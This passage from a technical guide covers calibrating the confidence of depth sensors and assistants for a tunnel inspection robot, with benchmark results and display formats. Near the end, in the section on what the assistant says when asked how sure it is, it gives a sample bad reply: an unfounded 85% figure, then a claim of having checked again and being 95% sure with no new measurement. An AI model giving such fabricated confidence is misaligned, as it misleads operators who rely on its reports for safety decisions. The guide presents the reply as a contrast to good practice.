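where e is the distance between the predicted and true 3D points and α is a fixed constant. High confidence multiplies the cost of an error, but the second term rewards high confidence. For a group of pixels that share the same C, the minimum is at C = α divided by their average error. Turned around, α/C is the average error that the confidence implies. If α is 0.2, a confidence of 4 implies an average error of 0.05. That figure is not necessarily in metres, because most of these models train on scenes rescaled to a common size. It is also an average error in 3D position, which differs from the standard deviation used for the robot.

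Deng and colleagues compared this implied error with the actual error and found that confidence ranked the errors roughly correctly. The median rank correlation within images was 0.43, where 1 is a perfect ordering and 0 is none. All but two of the 168 combinations passed a low threshold of 0.10. The ranking was less reliable on individual images. In half of the combinations, the correlation was negative on more than 8% of the images, so pixels with higher confidence in those images tended to have larger errors.

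The implied error was usually too small, by a median factor of 2.4 across all combinations and 2.8 for the five models that were trained on true 3D measurements. The understatement was worst where confidence was highest. The table gives medians over the datasets for those five models.

| Model | Rank correlation within images | Actual error ÷ implied error, lowest confidence | Same, highest confidence | Coverage of 90% intervals |
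|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUSt3R | 0.49 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 71% |
| MonST3R | 0.47 | 1.7 | 3.2 | 50% |
| CUT3R | 0.45 | 2.0 | 7.6 | 40% |
| St4RTrack | 0.31 | 2.3 | 6.1 | 40% |
| MASt3R | 0.39 | 2.1 | 15.2 | 29% |

For five models, intervals that should have contained the true point 90% of the time contained it 29% to 71% of the time. A sixth model, StreamVGGT, was trained on another model's output. Its intervals had the correct 90% coverage when measured against that output, but its implied error was 2.2 times too small when measured against true measurements. The researchers could not calculate coverage for the seventh, VGGT, because its developers have not published α.

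More training would not solve the problem. Deng and colleagues trained a new confidence output for DUSt3R, which was well calibrated on the training images but overconfident on others. St4RTrack also underestimated its error far less on scenes it had trained on, where its error ratio was 0.98, than on unseen scenes from the same datasets, where it was 6.05. This kind of confidence describes the errors a model made in training, so a designer should expect it to be wrong in a new tunnel.

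Whether the intervals are too narrow or too wide depends on the method. Deng and colleagues also tested Marigold, which takes its uncertainty from the disagreement among ten sampled predictions, and its 90% intervals covered only 17% to 41% of pixels. UniDepth v2 predicts its error directly, and the predicted errors were 3 to 34 times the actual ones. A rule that always widens the interval would make UniDepth's intervals even less useful.

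The audit did not separate bright scenes from dark ones, so the effect of darkness on the understatement is unknown. Splitting the datasets into indoor and outdoor, static and moving, or real and synthetic changed the understatement by a factor of at most 1.6.

### A repair with two constants

The simplest repair multiplies every implied error by the same number. When Deng and colleagues fitted that number on half of a dataset's scenes and tested it on the other half, the median combination went from 2.4 times off to 1.14. But a single number can't fix an understatement that grows with confidence. The corrected errors became too large at the lowest confidence and were still about a third too small at the highest.

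Their preferred repair uses two constants:

corrected error = A × (implied error)ᵇ.

The constant a changes the overall size of the errors. When b is less than 1, the formula raises small implied errors by a larger factor than large ones, which corrects for overconfidence. With the median constants for DUSt3R, it multiplies the implied error by about 1.4 where the confidence is 2 and by about 2.3 where the confidence is 20. The correction does not change the ranking of the pixels.

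On held-out scenes, the two constants brought the median combination to 1.11 times off, and 90% intervals covered 90.5% over a dataset as a whole. On a new dataset, constants fitted on the other twelve left the median combination 1.35 times off, compared with 2.4 before. That is a large gain from two numbers, but about a quarter of the combinations got no closer to the correct size, and MASt3R was still 2.2 times off. Refitting on a few scenes from the new dataset brought every model to between 1.06 and 1.18 times off, so it is worth collecting even a few reference distances where the system will work.

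Even after the repair, only about a third of individual held-out scenes had coverage within five percentage points of the target. Four published refinements, which gave more weight to calibration images with a similar pattern of confidence, did no better. Fitting a separate multiplier to each test scene brought about 87% of them within five points, but this requires knowing the true distances that the system is meant to estimate. The inspection robot's intervals could therefore have the right coverage over the whole tunnel but still be too narrow in one duct and too wide in another.

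### Conformal calibration step by step

Conformal calibration builds an interval directly from measured errors, without assuming that they follow a bell curve. To get a 90% interval for the robot in one lighting band, an evaluator would do the following:

1. Take 199 readings that nobody used to develop or tune the system, each with a true distance from the laser.
2. Calculate the size of each error, ignoring its sign.
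3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest.
4. Use the 180th smallest as the half-width of the interval.

If the 180th error is 0.17 m (an invented figure), every new reading in that band gets an interval of plus or minus 0.17 m. A reading of 4.0 m is reported as 3.83 to 4.17 m.

The 180th error is the right one because a new error could fall into any of 200 positions relative to the 199 old ones: below them all, between any two neighbours or above them all. If the new case comes from the same source as the old ones, each position is equally likely. In 180 of the 200 positions, or 90%, the new error is no larger than the 180th old one. For n errors, the rank to use is 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up.

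The 90% is an average over all the calibration sets an evaluator might have drawn. With 199 readings, the actual coverage varies from set to set with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. With 19 readings, the evaluator would use the 18th smallest error, and the standard deviation would rise to about 6.5 points. Fewer than nine readings can't support a 90% interval, because the required rank would be higher than the number of errors.

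The robot's operator mainly needs to know that the gap isn't shorter than reported. The evaluator therefore subtracts the true distance from each reading, keeps the sign of each result, and takes the 180th smallest. Subtracting that figure from a new reading gives a lower limit that should hold 90% of the time. With the robot's illustrative errors, a reading of 4.0 m would mean "at least 3.87 m" in good light and "at least 3.49 m" in near darkness.

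The same errors can give a probability for a fixed limit. If 137 of 199 dark readings near 4 m overstated the distance by no more than the spare 0.2 m, the chance that there is enough room is about 69%. The standard error is a little over 3 percentage points, so "68.8%" would be far too precise.

A variant of the method uses built-in uncertainty values. *Repairing Shape-Prior Shortcuts in Long-Range Single-Shot Fringe Projection Profilometry* (Haroon, Fleming and Li, 2026) divides each calibration error by the uncertainty value for that measurement, finds the 90th percentile of the results, and multiplies every new uncertainty value by that number. If the number is 2, a reading with a raw uncertainty of 0.1 m gets an interval of plus or minus 0.2 m, and one with 0.3 m gets plus or minus 0.6 m. The raw values can be in any unit, since the multiplier converts them to metres.

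The calculated confidence relies on new cases resembling the calibration cases. The technical condition is exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the old and new errors is equally likely. A scratched lens, a software update or a wetter tunnel breaks this condition, and the formula does not detect the change. A larger calibration set does not help if it comes from a tunnel unlike the one where the system is used.

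Haroon and colleagues showed that coverage can miss its target even without an obvious change of conditions. They applied the method to two networks that estimate depth from a projected stripe pattern, using synthetic images of objects about 2 m away. The 90% intervals covered 84% of pixels for one network and 95% for the other. Haroon and colleagues caution that they treated each pixel as a separate case, although neighbouring pixels tend to share errors. Their calibration data came from only 30 views of objects, so it contained far less independent evidence than the number of pixels suggests. The robot's evaluator faces the same problem with successive video frames.

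### Calibrating each lighting band separately

Suppose 80% of the calibration cases are daytime and 20% are night. The evaluator pools them, finds one half-width and checks that 90% of the true distances fall inside the intervals. Coverage could still be 97% by day and 62% at night, because

0.8 × 97% + 0.2 × 62% = 90%.

If the robot later does only night shifts, its coverage falls to 62% although nothing about the camera has changed.

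The gap is wider with the robot's illustrative errors of 0.1 m in good light and 0.4 m in near darkness. The table uses the same 80/20 mix.

| Calibration | Half-width, good light | Coverage | Half-width, near darkness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 0.28 m | over 99% | 0.28 m | 52% |
| Separate | 0.16 m | 90% | 0.66 m | 90% |

Pooling therefore encourages under-reliance in the light and over-reliance in the dark, and an evaluator who looks only at the total won't see either.

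To calibrate each light band separately, the evaluator repeats the four steps using only that band's errors. The robot's software then looks up the half-width for the current light. Statisticians call this Mondrian conformal prediction. It gives 90% coverage in every band, as long as new readings in a band resemble those used to calibrate it and the software assigns them to the right band.

Using separate bands requires more data. Five bands with 199 independent readings each need 995 readings in total, and splitting them further by range or surface multiplies that number. Fewer, broader bands are easier to fill but mix conditions with different errors. An evaluator can start with bands for conditions where the sensor's physics gives reason to expect different errors, then merge any two bands whose errors turn out to be similar.

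### The robot's corrected figures

Suppose the robot's stereo software reports a distance of 4.0 m in low light, with a spread of 0.19 m, which is what the stereo formula gives for a matching error of one pixel. If the errors follow a bell curve, the chance that the true distance is at least 3.8 m is about 85%.

If the real spread is 2.4 times as large, or 0.46 m, the chance of turning without hitting anything falls to about 67%. An operator who turns when that chance is 80% or more would turn on the uncorrected figure and hit something about one time in three. With the corrected figure, the same operator would stop.

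The factor of 2.4 comes from the audit by Deng and colleagues and is only an illustration. It is a median for reconstruction networks, and no one has shown that it applies to a stereo camera in a dark tunnel. The factor also varies among the audited models. The robot's chance of having enough room would be 72% with DUSt3R's median factor of 1.78 and 57% with MASt3R's 5.65.

A designer who has measurements from the tunnel doesn't need to borrow figures from elsewhere. The robot's illustrative spread in near darkness was 0.4 m, which is 2.1 times the stated 0.19 m. That spread gives a chance of 69%, which is the figure to print for the dark duct.

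### Good and bad reports in the same light

A confidence percentage based only on light can be right on average for a band, as 69% is for the robot's dark readings of 4.0 m. It also changes when the robot moves from the lit hall into the dark duct.

If every reading carries the same 69% confidence, the operator can't tell which 69 out of 100 are good. An operator with a fixed threshold will either accept all 100 and have 31 collisions or reject all 100 and give up 69 safe turns.

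Using more information about each reading could make the confidence figure more useful. Suppose, again with invented figures, that half of the dark readings are of pipes with plenty of visible detail, and the robot has room to turn in 44 of those 50 cases. The other half are of wet concrete, where reflections tend to make the gap look longer than it is, and the robot has room in 25 of 50. The band's 69% is correct overall, but the true figures are 88% for the pipes and 50% for the concrete. Given these separate figures, an operator who turns at 80% or more would turn for the pipes and stop for the concrete, resulting in 44 safe turns and 6 collisions. With the single figure of 69%, the operator would not have turned at all.

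Built-in confidence may provide that information, since stereo matching scores and learned variance can differ between a pipe and a patch of wet concrete in the same light. The designer can divide each error in a band by that reading's uncertainty value, as Haroon and colleagues do, so that measured errors set the overall interval width and built-in uncertainty adjusts it for each reading. This still guarantees coverage only for the band as a whole, so a confident mistake would get a narrow interval that misses the true distance.

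Whether the adjustment is worthwhile depends on how well the uncertainty value identifies the worst errors. When Haroon and colleagues removed the 5% of pixels with the highest uncertainty, one network's root mean square error fell from 20.6 to 7.4 mm. The other's fell only from 28.4 to 27.4 mm, although its uncertainty had the higher rank correlation with error (0.41, compared with 0.30). An uncertainty value with a moderate correlation can therefore be much more useful than one with a somewhat higher correlation if it better identifies the worst errors.

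The robot's evaluator can check this within the dark band by splitting the held-out readings into halves with higher and lower built-in confidence values and comparing their errors. The readings compared must come from the same band and similar distances, or the comparison may only show again that dark or distant readings are worse. If the two halves have similar errors, the built-in value adds no information in that band, and the designer should print the band's figure for every reading in it.

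## When a language model gives the distance and the confidence

Some operators never see the sensor's output. They ask an assistant built on a language model how far away the pipe is and how confident it is, and the assistant answers both in one sentence. "4.0 m, and I'm 85% confident" reads the same whether the 85% is based on 199 laser measurements or on no data, so the designer has to know how the system produced each figure.

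### Three ways to arrive at 4.0 m

The robot's assistant could estimate the distance from the camera picture alone. A vision-language model generates that estimate as text, and it generates any percentage it adds, called stated confidence, in the same way. Nothing in this process compares the estimate with the true distance. An evaluator can calibrate the model's answers against measured distances, as with any sensor, but until then the percentage has no measured basis.

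The assistant could instead call a measuring tool, software that finds the obstacle and calculates its distance. An evaluator can measure the tool's error, but the reply also depends on whether the model called the tool, pointed it at the right object and reported the result. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is enough room to turn in 98% of cases when the model uses the tool. On one question in ten the model skips the tool and guesses, and then there is enough room only half the time. Overall, there is enough room in 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 50%, or about 93%, of cases. If the designer printed 98% on every reply, the figure would be wrong mainly for the guesses, and the operator couldn't tell which replies were guesses.

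The assistant could instead relay a sensor reading and the confidence that the robot's software has looked up for the current lighting band. That percentage is based on the calibration measurements. The assistant adds no information about the distance, but it could introduce errors when copying the figures.

### Distances judged from the picture

Bhat and Yamasaki (2026), in *Consistent Yet Wrong*, tested the first design with ViewDiag, a set of 1,308 questions. Each question asks for the distance in metres between two marked regions of a picture. The set covers 176 pairs of regions, and each pair appears in 2 to 10 pictures taken from different positions. Most pictures show synthetic rooms, and the rest show real rooms and streets.

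The true distance between two objects stays the same when the camera moves, so an accurate model should give much the same answer from every position. ViewDiag tests an assumption engineers sometimes make, that a model which keeps giving the same answer must have understood the scene.

| Model | Average error | Share of answers that were its most common figure | Effective number of different answers |
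|---|---|---|---|
| ZoeDepth | 4.59 m | 1% | 450 |
| DepthLM | 5.77 m | 4% | 147 |
| InternVL3-8B | 6.22 m | 19% | 12 |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 6.40 m | 30% | 7.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 6.42 m | 40% | 7.2 |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 7.79 m | 56% | 3.2 |

ZoeDepth is an ordinary depth network with no language model, and DepthLM is a vision-language model adapted to estimate depth. The other four models are general-purpose. The last column is 1/Σp², where p is the share of answers that gave each distance, so a model that gave seven distances equally often would score 7.

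Qwen2-VL-7B gave the same distance for 40% of the questions, or roughly 525 of them. No pair appears in more than 10 pictures, so the model must have given that distance for at least 50 or so different pairs. Its answers were stable largely because it gave only a few different distances.

Street scenes account for much of the average error. On the 72 questions about real rooms, MiniCPM-V-4.5 was off by 0.58 m on average and InternVL3-8B by 0.71 m. These errors are still about three times the robot's 0.2 m margin. A fixed correction would not help much. Multiplying every answer by the best single factor cut the error of one weak model, VILA1.5-3B, from 15.14 to 6.84 m, but it made InternVL3-8B slightly worse.

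These results matter to an operator who doubts a reading and asks again. Suppose the assistant estimates 4.0 m from the picture, the operator backs the robot up half a metre, and the assistant gives 4.0 m again. The operator might notice that the answer should have changed. If the operator instead moves the robot sideways and gets 4.0 m again, the second answer looks like an independent measurement, but it doesn't confirm the first if the model tends to give that figure anyway.

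Bhat and Yamasaki set the models to give the same output for the same input, so they did not ask about the same picture twice. Under ordinary settings, the wording and even the number may vary between attempts, but the attempts can still share an error, as the networks in an ensemble can. A useful check has to come from something likely to fail in a different way, such as a laser rangefinder.

### Results for newer models

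The general-purpose models in that table are small and open, and several are now old. Tests of larger, more recent models suggest that they are still weak at estimating distance, though none of these tests repeats ViewDiag's.

*FlowBench* (2026) includes questions about real scenes and about simulated rooms that offer few cues to absolute size. At low reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 88.4% on the real scenes and 54.6% on the simulated ones, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 85.3% and 56.6%. Both models' scores fell most on questions that depend on metric distance. In one such category, Closest Three, Astra's score fell by 72 points and Fable's by 52. People's scores fell by only 13 points overall. The distances that decided the answers were between 0.35 and 1.25 m. The robot's operator works at the same scale, and a bare service tunnel, like the simulated rooms, contains few objects of familiar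 size.

*Metric-Bench* (2026), a test on indoor scenes, also found that distance was the weakest category for most models. The researchers trained their own model for the task, and it beat every other model they tried, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only 47% of its answers were within a factor of 1.25 of the true value. Most models did better on depth than on other measurements. The robot's operator needs the depth from camera to obstacle, whereas ViewDiag tests the distance between two things in the scene, so tests like ViewDiag may overstate the error on depth.

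Operators often ask whether there is room instead of asking for a distance. *CueClash* (Dan, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash on this kind of question, using rendered scenes of coloured blocks. Each item states that an object would, or would not, fit through the gap between two others. In half the items, the picture is misleading because the object and the gap are at different distances from the camera or the gap is angled away from the camera.

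The dangerous case for a robot is an object that is too wide for the gap but looks narrow because it is farther away. Opus 5.5 got 80 to 87% of these items right, depending on the difficulty level. GPT-5.5 got 47 to 50% and Gemini 33 to 63%, where guessing would get 50%. Each figure comes from only 30 items, so small differences mean little. More reasoning helped. Across all the misleading gap items at the middle difficulty level, GPT-5.5 rose from 33% at low effort to 57% at high effort.

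The same models answered 99 to 100% of items correctly when Dan gave them the objects' positions on the ground as numbers and defined each relation exactly. They can do the geometry once they have the measurements, which is a good reason to take the measurements from a sensor.

But supplying numbers doesn't guarantee that the model will use them. Dan measured how far the answers followed the picture by subtracting accuracy on the misleading items from accuracy on the rest. On the gap question, the difference for Gemini was 18 points when it had exact pixel measurements and no picture, and 42 when it had both. The difference for GPT-5.5 rose from 42 to 68. Dan suggests that the picture may partly override the text. An assistant that receives both a camera frame and a sensor reading faces the same risk, so having the robot's software insert the measured distance into the reply is safer than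 having the model write it.

### What a measuring tool adds

In *Seeing Is Not Measuring*, Grange and Glantz (2026) gave measuring tools to one small model, Qwen3.5-4B, and asked it 401 questions about distances between objects in real rooms. The tools locate each object as a 3D box and calculate the distance between the boxes. An answer's score is the fraction it meets of ten error tolerances, which range from 50% of the true distance down to 5%. An answer of 4.5 m for a true distance of 4.0 m is 12.5% off, so it meets eight of the ten and scores 0.8.

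| Source of the distance | Score |
|---|---|
| Model alone, without pictures | 0.29 |
| Model alone, with pictures | 0.46 |
| Tools with the OVMono3D detector | 0.26 |
| Tools with the Cube R-CNN detector | 0.32 |
| Tools with a flat detector and a depth network | 0.32 |
| Tools with the WildDet3D detector | 0.74 |
| Tools with the true boxes | 0.94 |

The tools improved the model's answers a great deal with WildDet3D but made them worse with the other three. With OVMono3D, the answers were worse than the model's guesses without any pictures. The depth network sometimes returned implausible values, up to 10,187 m. "Measured with a depth tool" is therefore no evidence that a distance is accurate until someone has measured the tool's error where it will be used.

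The gain from 0.46 to 0.74 may be partly due to the set-up. Grange and Glantz used the true boxes to pick the one or two frames that showed the objects best, while the model without tools worked from 16 frames. A robot could not pick frames this way because it has no true boxes. The study also covers only one small model, and a stronger one would probably start from a higher score.

A script running the Cube R-CNN tools without a language model scored 0.28, and the model calling the same tools scored 0.32. Grange and Glantz explain that when a detector misses an object, the model may guess, which can raise the score. This is still bad for the operator, because the guess looks like a measurement. On a separate set of questions about direction, the model answered without calling any tool 23% of the time. The robot's software should therefore record every tool call and attach a measured confidence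 only when the log contains a valid result for that question.

Clearer error messages reduce the problem. The original messages gave the model no hint of what to do next. In a trial on 80 questions, messages that named the missing step cut tool errors from 138 to 36 and raised the distance score from 0.58 to 0.88.

The tool must also measure the distance the operator needs. Even with perfect boxes, measuring from centre to centre gave an average error of 0.64 m against the benchmark's answers, which are distances between surfaces. Measuring between surfaces reduced the error to 0.08 m. A tool that measures to the centre of a thick pipe will always overstate the robot's gap to it.

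### What stated confidence is worth

If the model has no measured figure to pass on, the operator can still ask it for a confidence, and it will usually give one. Researchers often judge these confidences by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

Imran and Lee (2026), in *Predicting When to Trust Vision-Language Models for Spatial Reasoning*, compared ways of predicting when a model is right about spatial relations such as left, above and near. Self-assessment, which combined the model's stated confidence with its agreement across five phrasings of the question, scored 0.503 for a model called BLIP-2. A geometric check, in which a separate detector finds the two objects and compares their positions, did no better by itself, at 0.493. A small classifier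 scored 0.674 by combining the check with the objects' overlap, the quality of the detection and the model's own word probabilities. Without the geometric check, the classifier's score fell to 0.503.

This is some evidence for looking outside the model, and another sign that asking again in different words achieves little, but it is limited. The two models tested, BLIP-2 and CLIP, are old and were right only about half the time. The test had 312 images, and none of the questions involved distances in metres.

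In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had 15 models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, state their confidence after finishing a task. The recent models were noticeably better calibrated. They were also generally better at telling their successes from their failures on simulated customer service, but not on GAIA, a set of research and file-handling tasks, where some of the latest models were worse. None of the tasks was spatial. If the GAIA pattern held for distances, the assistant's percentages would be right on average but would give operators little help in telling accurate readings from inaccurate ones, like the flat 69% on every dark reading of 4.0 m.

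### Training a model to state its confidence

An answer about a picture can be wrong because the model misread the picture or because it reasoned badly from a correct reading. Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026), in *VL-Calibration*, trained an open model, Qwen3-VL, to give a separate confidence for each step. The system combines the visual confidence v and the reasoning confidence r with the harmonic mean, 2vr/(v + r). If v is 0.3 and r is 0.9, the result is 0.45, compared with an ordinary average of 0.6. Low visual confidence therefore pulls the combined confidence down even when the reasoning confidence is high.

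The training penalty is the square of the gap between the confidence the model gives and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average penalty is smallest when the confidence equals the model's true chance of being right. For answers that are right 69% of the time, the average penalty is 0.28 at a confidence of 0.95, 0.25 at 0.5 and 0.21 at 0.69.

Visual confidence needed a different training target because nobody had marked the model's descriptions of the pictures as right or wrong. Xiao and colleagues covered 80% of each picture and measured how much the model's word probabilities changed. A large change suggests that the description depends on the picture. They combined this change with a measure of how concentrated the probabilities were on one word, and used the result as the target.

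Over 13 test sets, the 4-billion-parameter model's average calibration error fell from 0.421 to 0.098, and its AUROC rose from 0.52 to 0.76. The 8-billion-parameter model's calibration error fell from 0.401 to 0.071 according to the paper's table, though the paper's text gives the starting value as 0.204. Accuracy also rose, from 52% to 73% for the smaller model.

The test closest to the robot's problem used maths questions that depend on a picture, with the picture removed. The original model's average stated confidence was still 0.70. The trained model's was 0.22 without the picture and 0.83 with it. An assistant that gives 70% confidence with no picture is unlikely to give a sensible figure for a dark picture, so the training addresses a real fault.

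Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, found a limit to the improvement. They kept the picture the same, replaced the model's written description of it with a different one, and checked whether the stated confidence changed. The original 4-billion-parameter model's confidence hardly moved in about 40% of swaps. After VL-Calibration training, it hardly moved in 82 to 90% of them. When they hid all of the trained model's description and reasoning from it, its average confidence rose slightly. The original model's confidence also hardly changed 79% of the time after phrases such as "wait" or "let me recheck".

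Yang and colleagues point out that a model could get a low calibration error just by learning how often it is right on questions of each difficulty. This would fit both sets of results. The trained model's confidence drops when the picture is missing, since its answers are then nearly always wrong, but it may stay high when the model has the picture and mistakes a shadow for a gap.

Both studies mainly used maths and general reasoning questions with a single right answer. To train a model to report its confidence in distance estimates, a designer would first have to define what counts as right, for example an error of no more than 0.2 m.

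There seems to be no published test that compares a vision-language model's distance estimate in metres and its stated confidence with the true distance, in either constant or varied lighting. The nearest evidence is a result by Du and colleagues (2026), cited by Yang and colleagues, that these models' confidence changes little when images are degraded. If this holds for darkness, an assistant that states 85% in the lit hall will also state about 85% in the duct.

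### What the assistant should say when asked how sure it is

The assistant should say where the distance came from. Operators should rely to different degrees on "the stereo camera reads 4.0 m" and "it looks like about 4 m to me", but they can't tell the two apart if the assistant reports both as "the pipe is 4 m away".

When a measured confidence is available, the language model should report it unchanged, along with the claim it applies to. For the robot in near darkness, the illustrative figure is a 69% chance that the true distance is at least 3.8 m. The model shouldn't raise or lower this figure based on how clear the picture looks, because the figure already accounts for the darkness.

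When there is no measured figure, the assistant should say so and give no percentage. Even a low percentage, such as 40%, would suggest that someone had measured it.

The figure should also stay the same when the operator presses for certainty. A hurried operator who asks "but are you sure?" three times has added no information about the tunnel. A new measurement adds information, and so does a report that something has changed, though the assistant should seldom respond to such a report with a new percentage. If the operator mentions water on the lens, the assistant should reply that the 69% came from tests with a clean lens and may be too high now. None of the studies above tested how well models keep to a figure under this kind of pressure, so an evaluator should test this before the robot goes into service.

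Developers' published guidelines give much the same advice. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks a confident wrong answer as the worst outcome, below a hedged wrong answer or no answer. It asks the assistant to express uncertainty when this would, or should, affect what the user does. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models (2026) asks them to convey neither more nor less confidence than they have.

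These rules concern the model's own uncertainty, so they need some adapting for a distance report. The *Model Spec* recommends everyday language over percentages unless the user or developer asks for figures. A measured 69% describes the camera's record, not the model's opinion, so the robot's designer should ask for it explicitly in the assistant's instructions. A model could follow Anthropic's rule by reporting its confidence faithfully and still mislead the operator if that confidence barely depends on the picture.

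When the camera reads 4.0 m in the dark duct, a bad reply would be: "It's pretty dark in there, but the pipe looks about 4 metres away. I'm 85% confident, so you should have room to turn." This presents the sensor reading as an impression, and it gives a percentage without any basis or a statement of what the percentage refers to. If pressed, the assistant might add, "Yes, I've checked again and I'm 95% sure," even though it has taken no new measurement.

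A good reply would be, "The stereo camera reads 4.0 m. In tests in this tunnel, in light this poor, when the camera gave readings like that, the true distance was at least the 3.8 m you need 69 times out of 100." If the operator asks whether the model is sure, it can answer, "It's still 69 out of 100, because I have no new measurement. If you turn on the lamp, I can take another reading and give you the figure for that light."

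If the camera returns no reading, the model should say, "The camera can't measure the distance here. I could guess from the picture, but nobody has tested my guesses in this lighting, so I wouldn't turn based on one."

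## Wording and displaying the report

Once the designer has a measured confidence, they must choose how to express it. They can report the same low-light reading in several true ways, each of which makes a different decision easy. For example, they could say that the camera reads 4.0 m, that the 90% interval runs from 3.25 to 4.75 m, or that there is a 67% chance that the gap is at least the 3.8 m the robot needs to turn. The robot's figures in this section are illustrative and use the corrected spread of 0.46 m.

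### One reading in seven formats

| Format | The robot's low-light report | Decision it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Distance plus percentage | "4.0 m, 34% sure to within 0.2 m" | Whether the reading is precise enough to record on a map |
| Interval | "3.25 to 4.75 m (90% sure)" | Whether to measure again before planning anything |
| Safe-side bound | "At least 3.25 m (95% sure)" | Which manoeuvres are safe, and how far to back up |
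| Chance of clearing a limit | "67% chance of at least 3.8 m" | Whether to make this turn now |
| Category | "4.0 m, confidence low" | Whether to look more closely |
| Words | "It's probably at least 3.8 m away" | Rough planning in conversation |
| Graphic | 20 dots along a scale, 7 of them short of a line at 3.8 m | How the chance changes from one limit to another |

The percentage for this reading ranges from 34 to 95 depending on the format, so a designer should choose one main format and keep to it.

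Reporting the chance of having at least 3.8 m of room gives the operator a direct answer, but only if the software knows what the operator wants to do. If the operator decides instead to extend an arm that needs only 3.0 m, the chance of having enough room is about 99%, but the screen still shows the 67% calculated for 3.8 m.

The safe-side bound works for any task. An operator who wants to be 95% sure can see that 3.25 m is enough for the arm but 0.55 m short of what the turn needs. Unlike a report of "67%" or "low", the bound also shows that backing up 0.55 m would make the turn acceptable, as long as the robot measures its own movement accurately.

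The interval includes the same lower figure but is easier to misread. A 90% interval of 3.25 to 4.75 m means there is a 5% chance that the gap is shorter than 3.25 m and a 5% chance that it is longer than 4.75 m. The chance that the gap is at least 3.25 m is therefore 95%, but an operator might well take it to be 90%. The operator must also work out the chance that the gap is at least 3.8 m.

### Speech, text and graphics in a road-salting task

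Stokes, Sanker and colleagues (2024), in *From Delays to Densities*, compared three ways of presenting a weather forecast. They had 109 people play the head of a road maintenance company, who decides on 12 nights whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000 of play money and an icy road cost $3,000, so it paid to salt whenever the chance of freezing was at least one in three. (At the same ratio of costs, the robot's 33% chance of a collision would make backing up and turning about equally good choices.)

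Some participants read the forecast as text, which gave the most likely temperature, a range with a 50% chance of containing the actual temperature, and the possible extremes. Others heard it from a synthetic voice or saw a graphic, either a smooth curve or a plot of 20 dots.

People who used text or graphics made nearly the best decisions possible given the costs. They were as likely to salt as not when the forecast temperature was within about 0.15°F of the ideal threshold. Listeners did not reach that point until the forecast was 0.4 to 0.5°F colder than the ideal. The forecasts had a standard deviation of about 1°F, so the chance of freezing was roughly 50% at the listeners' threshold.

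Yet listeners gave their forecasts the highest trust ratings, 9 to 17% above text and 6 to 14% above graphics. A designer who used a trust questionnaire to choose among these formats would have picked the one that led to the riskiest decisions. People who read text decided about as well as people who saw graphics but were less confident in their decisions.

Listeners could replay the forecast but played it only once in 72% of trials, so they may have forgotten some of the figures. The difference between speech and text was also less certain than that between speech and graphics. Still, the result is a reason not to rely on speech alone for a report with several numbers.

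### Intervals, dots and probability words

An interval bar shows the two ends of a range but not the chance that the value exceeds a limit between them. For this reason, *Decoupling Judgment and Decision Making* (2023) replaced interval bars with bars that showed exact probabilities. The robot could show a bar divided at 3.8 m, with 33% on the short side and 67% on the long side.

*Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions* (2020) tested intervals, curves, dots and animated outcomes, with and without a line marking the average. According to Stokes and colleagues, graphics that emphasised the average led people to overlook the uncertainty. A large "4.0 m" above a small interval could have the same effect on the robot's operator, who would compare 4.0 with 3.8 and turn. But Stokes and colleagues also report that showing a single best estimate has improved decisions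 about weather and transit, so the designer shouldn't necessarily remove the reading. A sensible compromise is to show it in smaller type than the bound or the chance of clearing the limit.

Each dot in the dot plot stands for an equal share of the possible distances, here 5%. The operator can count the dots beyond any limit instead of judging the area under a curve. Earlier research summarised by Stokes and colleagues found that dot plots led to better decisions and higher confidence than curves. Their own experiment showed no clear advantage for dots, but their analysis combined the comparison of dots and curves with others, such as plain versus hedged text.

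Dot plots also need explaining. In Stokes and colleagues' first pilot study, people thought that dots looked vaguer than a curve. In the second, which included an explanation, people ranked dots as more concrete than a curve. A twenty-dot plot is also coarse, because each dot stands for 5%. The robot's plot has 13 dots beyond 3.8 m, which an operator would read as 65%.

*Words or Numbers?* (2025) found that people translated the standard probability phrases of the UN's climate panel into very different numbers. Nationality may play a part. *Probablement, Wahrscheinlich, Likely?* (2022) cites a study in which German accountants took the probability phrases in accounting standards to mean much lower values than American accountants did. Suppose two operators turn only when the robot's confidence is at least 80%, and one takes "probably" to mean 60% while the other takes it to mean 85%. If the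 screen shows the robot's 67% as "probably", only the second operator will turn, though neither has misread the screen.

The effect of cautious wording seems to depend on whether it replaces a number or accompanies one. Earlier work cited by Stokes and colleagues found that people decided more cautiously when hedge words replaced numerical probabilities. In their own experiment, adding "might" and "could" to text that kept its numbers made no clear difference to decisions. A designer who wants to use "probably" can therefore write "probably (67%)". *Probablement, Wahrscheinlich, Likely?* reports that such combinations have helped people reason about probability.

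Small differences in phrasing can also matter. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) describe a study by Kim and colleagues in which people relied less on a language model's wrong answers when they included "I'm not sure, but...". An impersonal statement of uncertainty was less effective. The robot's assistant shouldn't use the first-person phrase for a sensor reading, because the uncertainty comes from the sensor rather than the model.

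### Decimals, colours and movement

Showing a continuous probability as a few categories can change what people choose, depending on where the boundaries fall. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*, Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt (2026) had 104 people match each of ten customer emails to one of eight prepared replies. An AI system ranked the replies and marked each with either a decimal score or a traffic light. For two of the emails, the system ranked the correct reply second.

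| Scores of the top two replies | Their traffic lights | Correct with decimals | Correct with lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.24 | Yellow and red | 51 of 53 people | 43 of 51 people |
| 0.57 and 0.43 | Both yellow | 35 of 53 people | 45 of 51 people |

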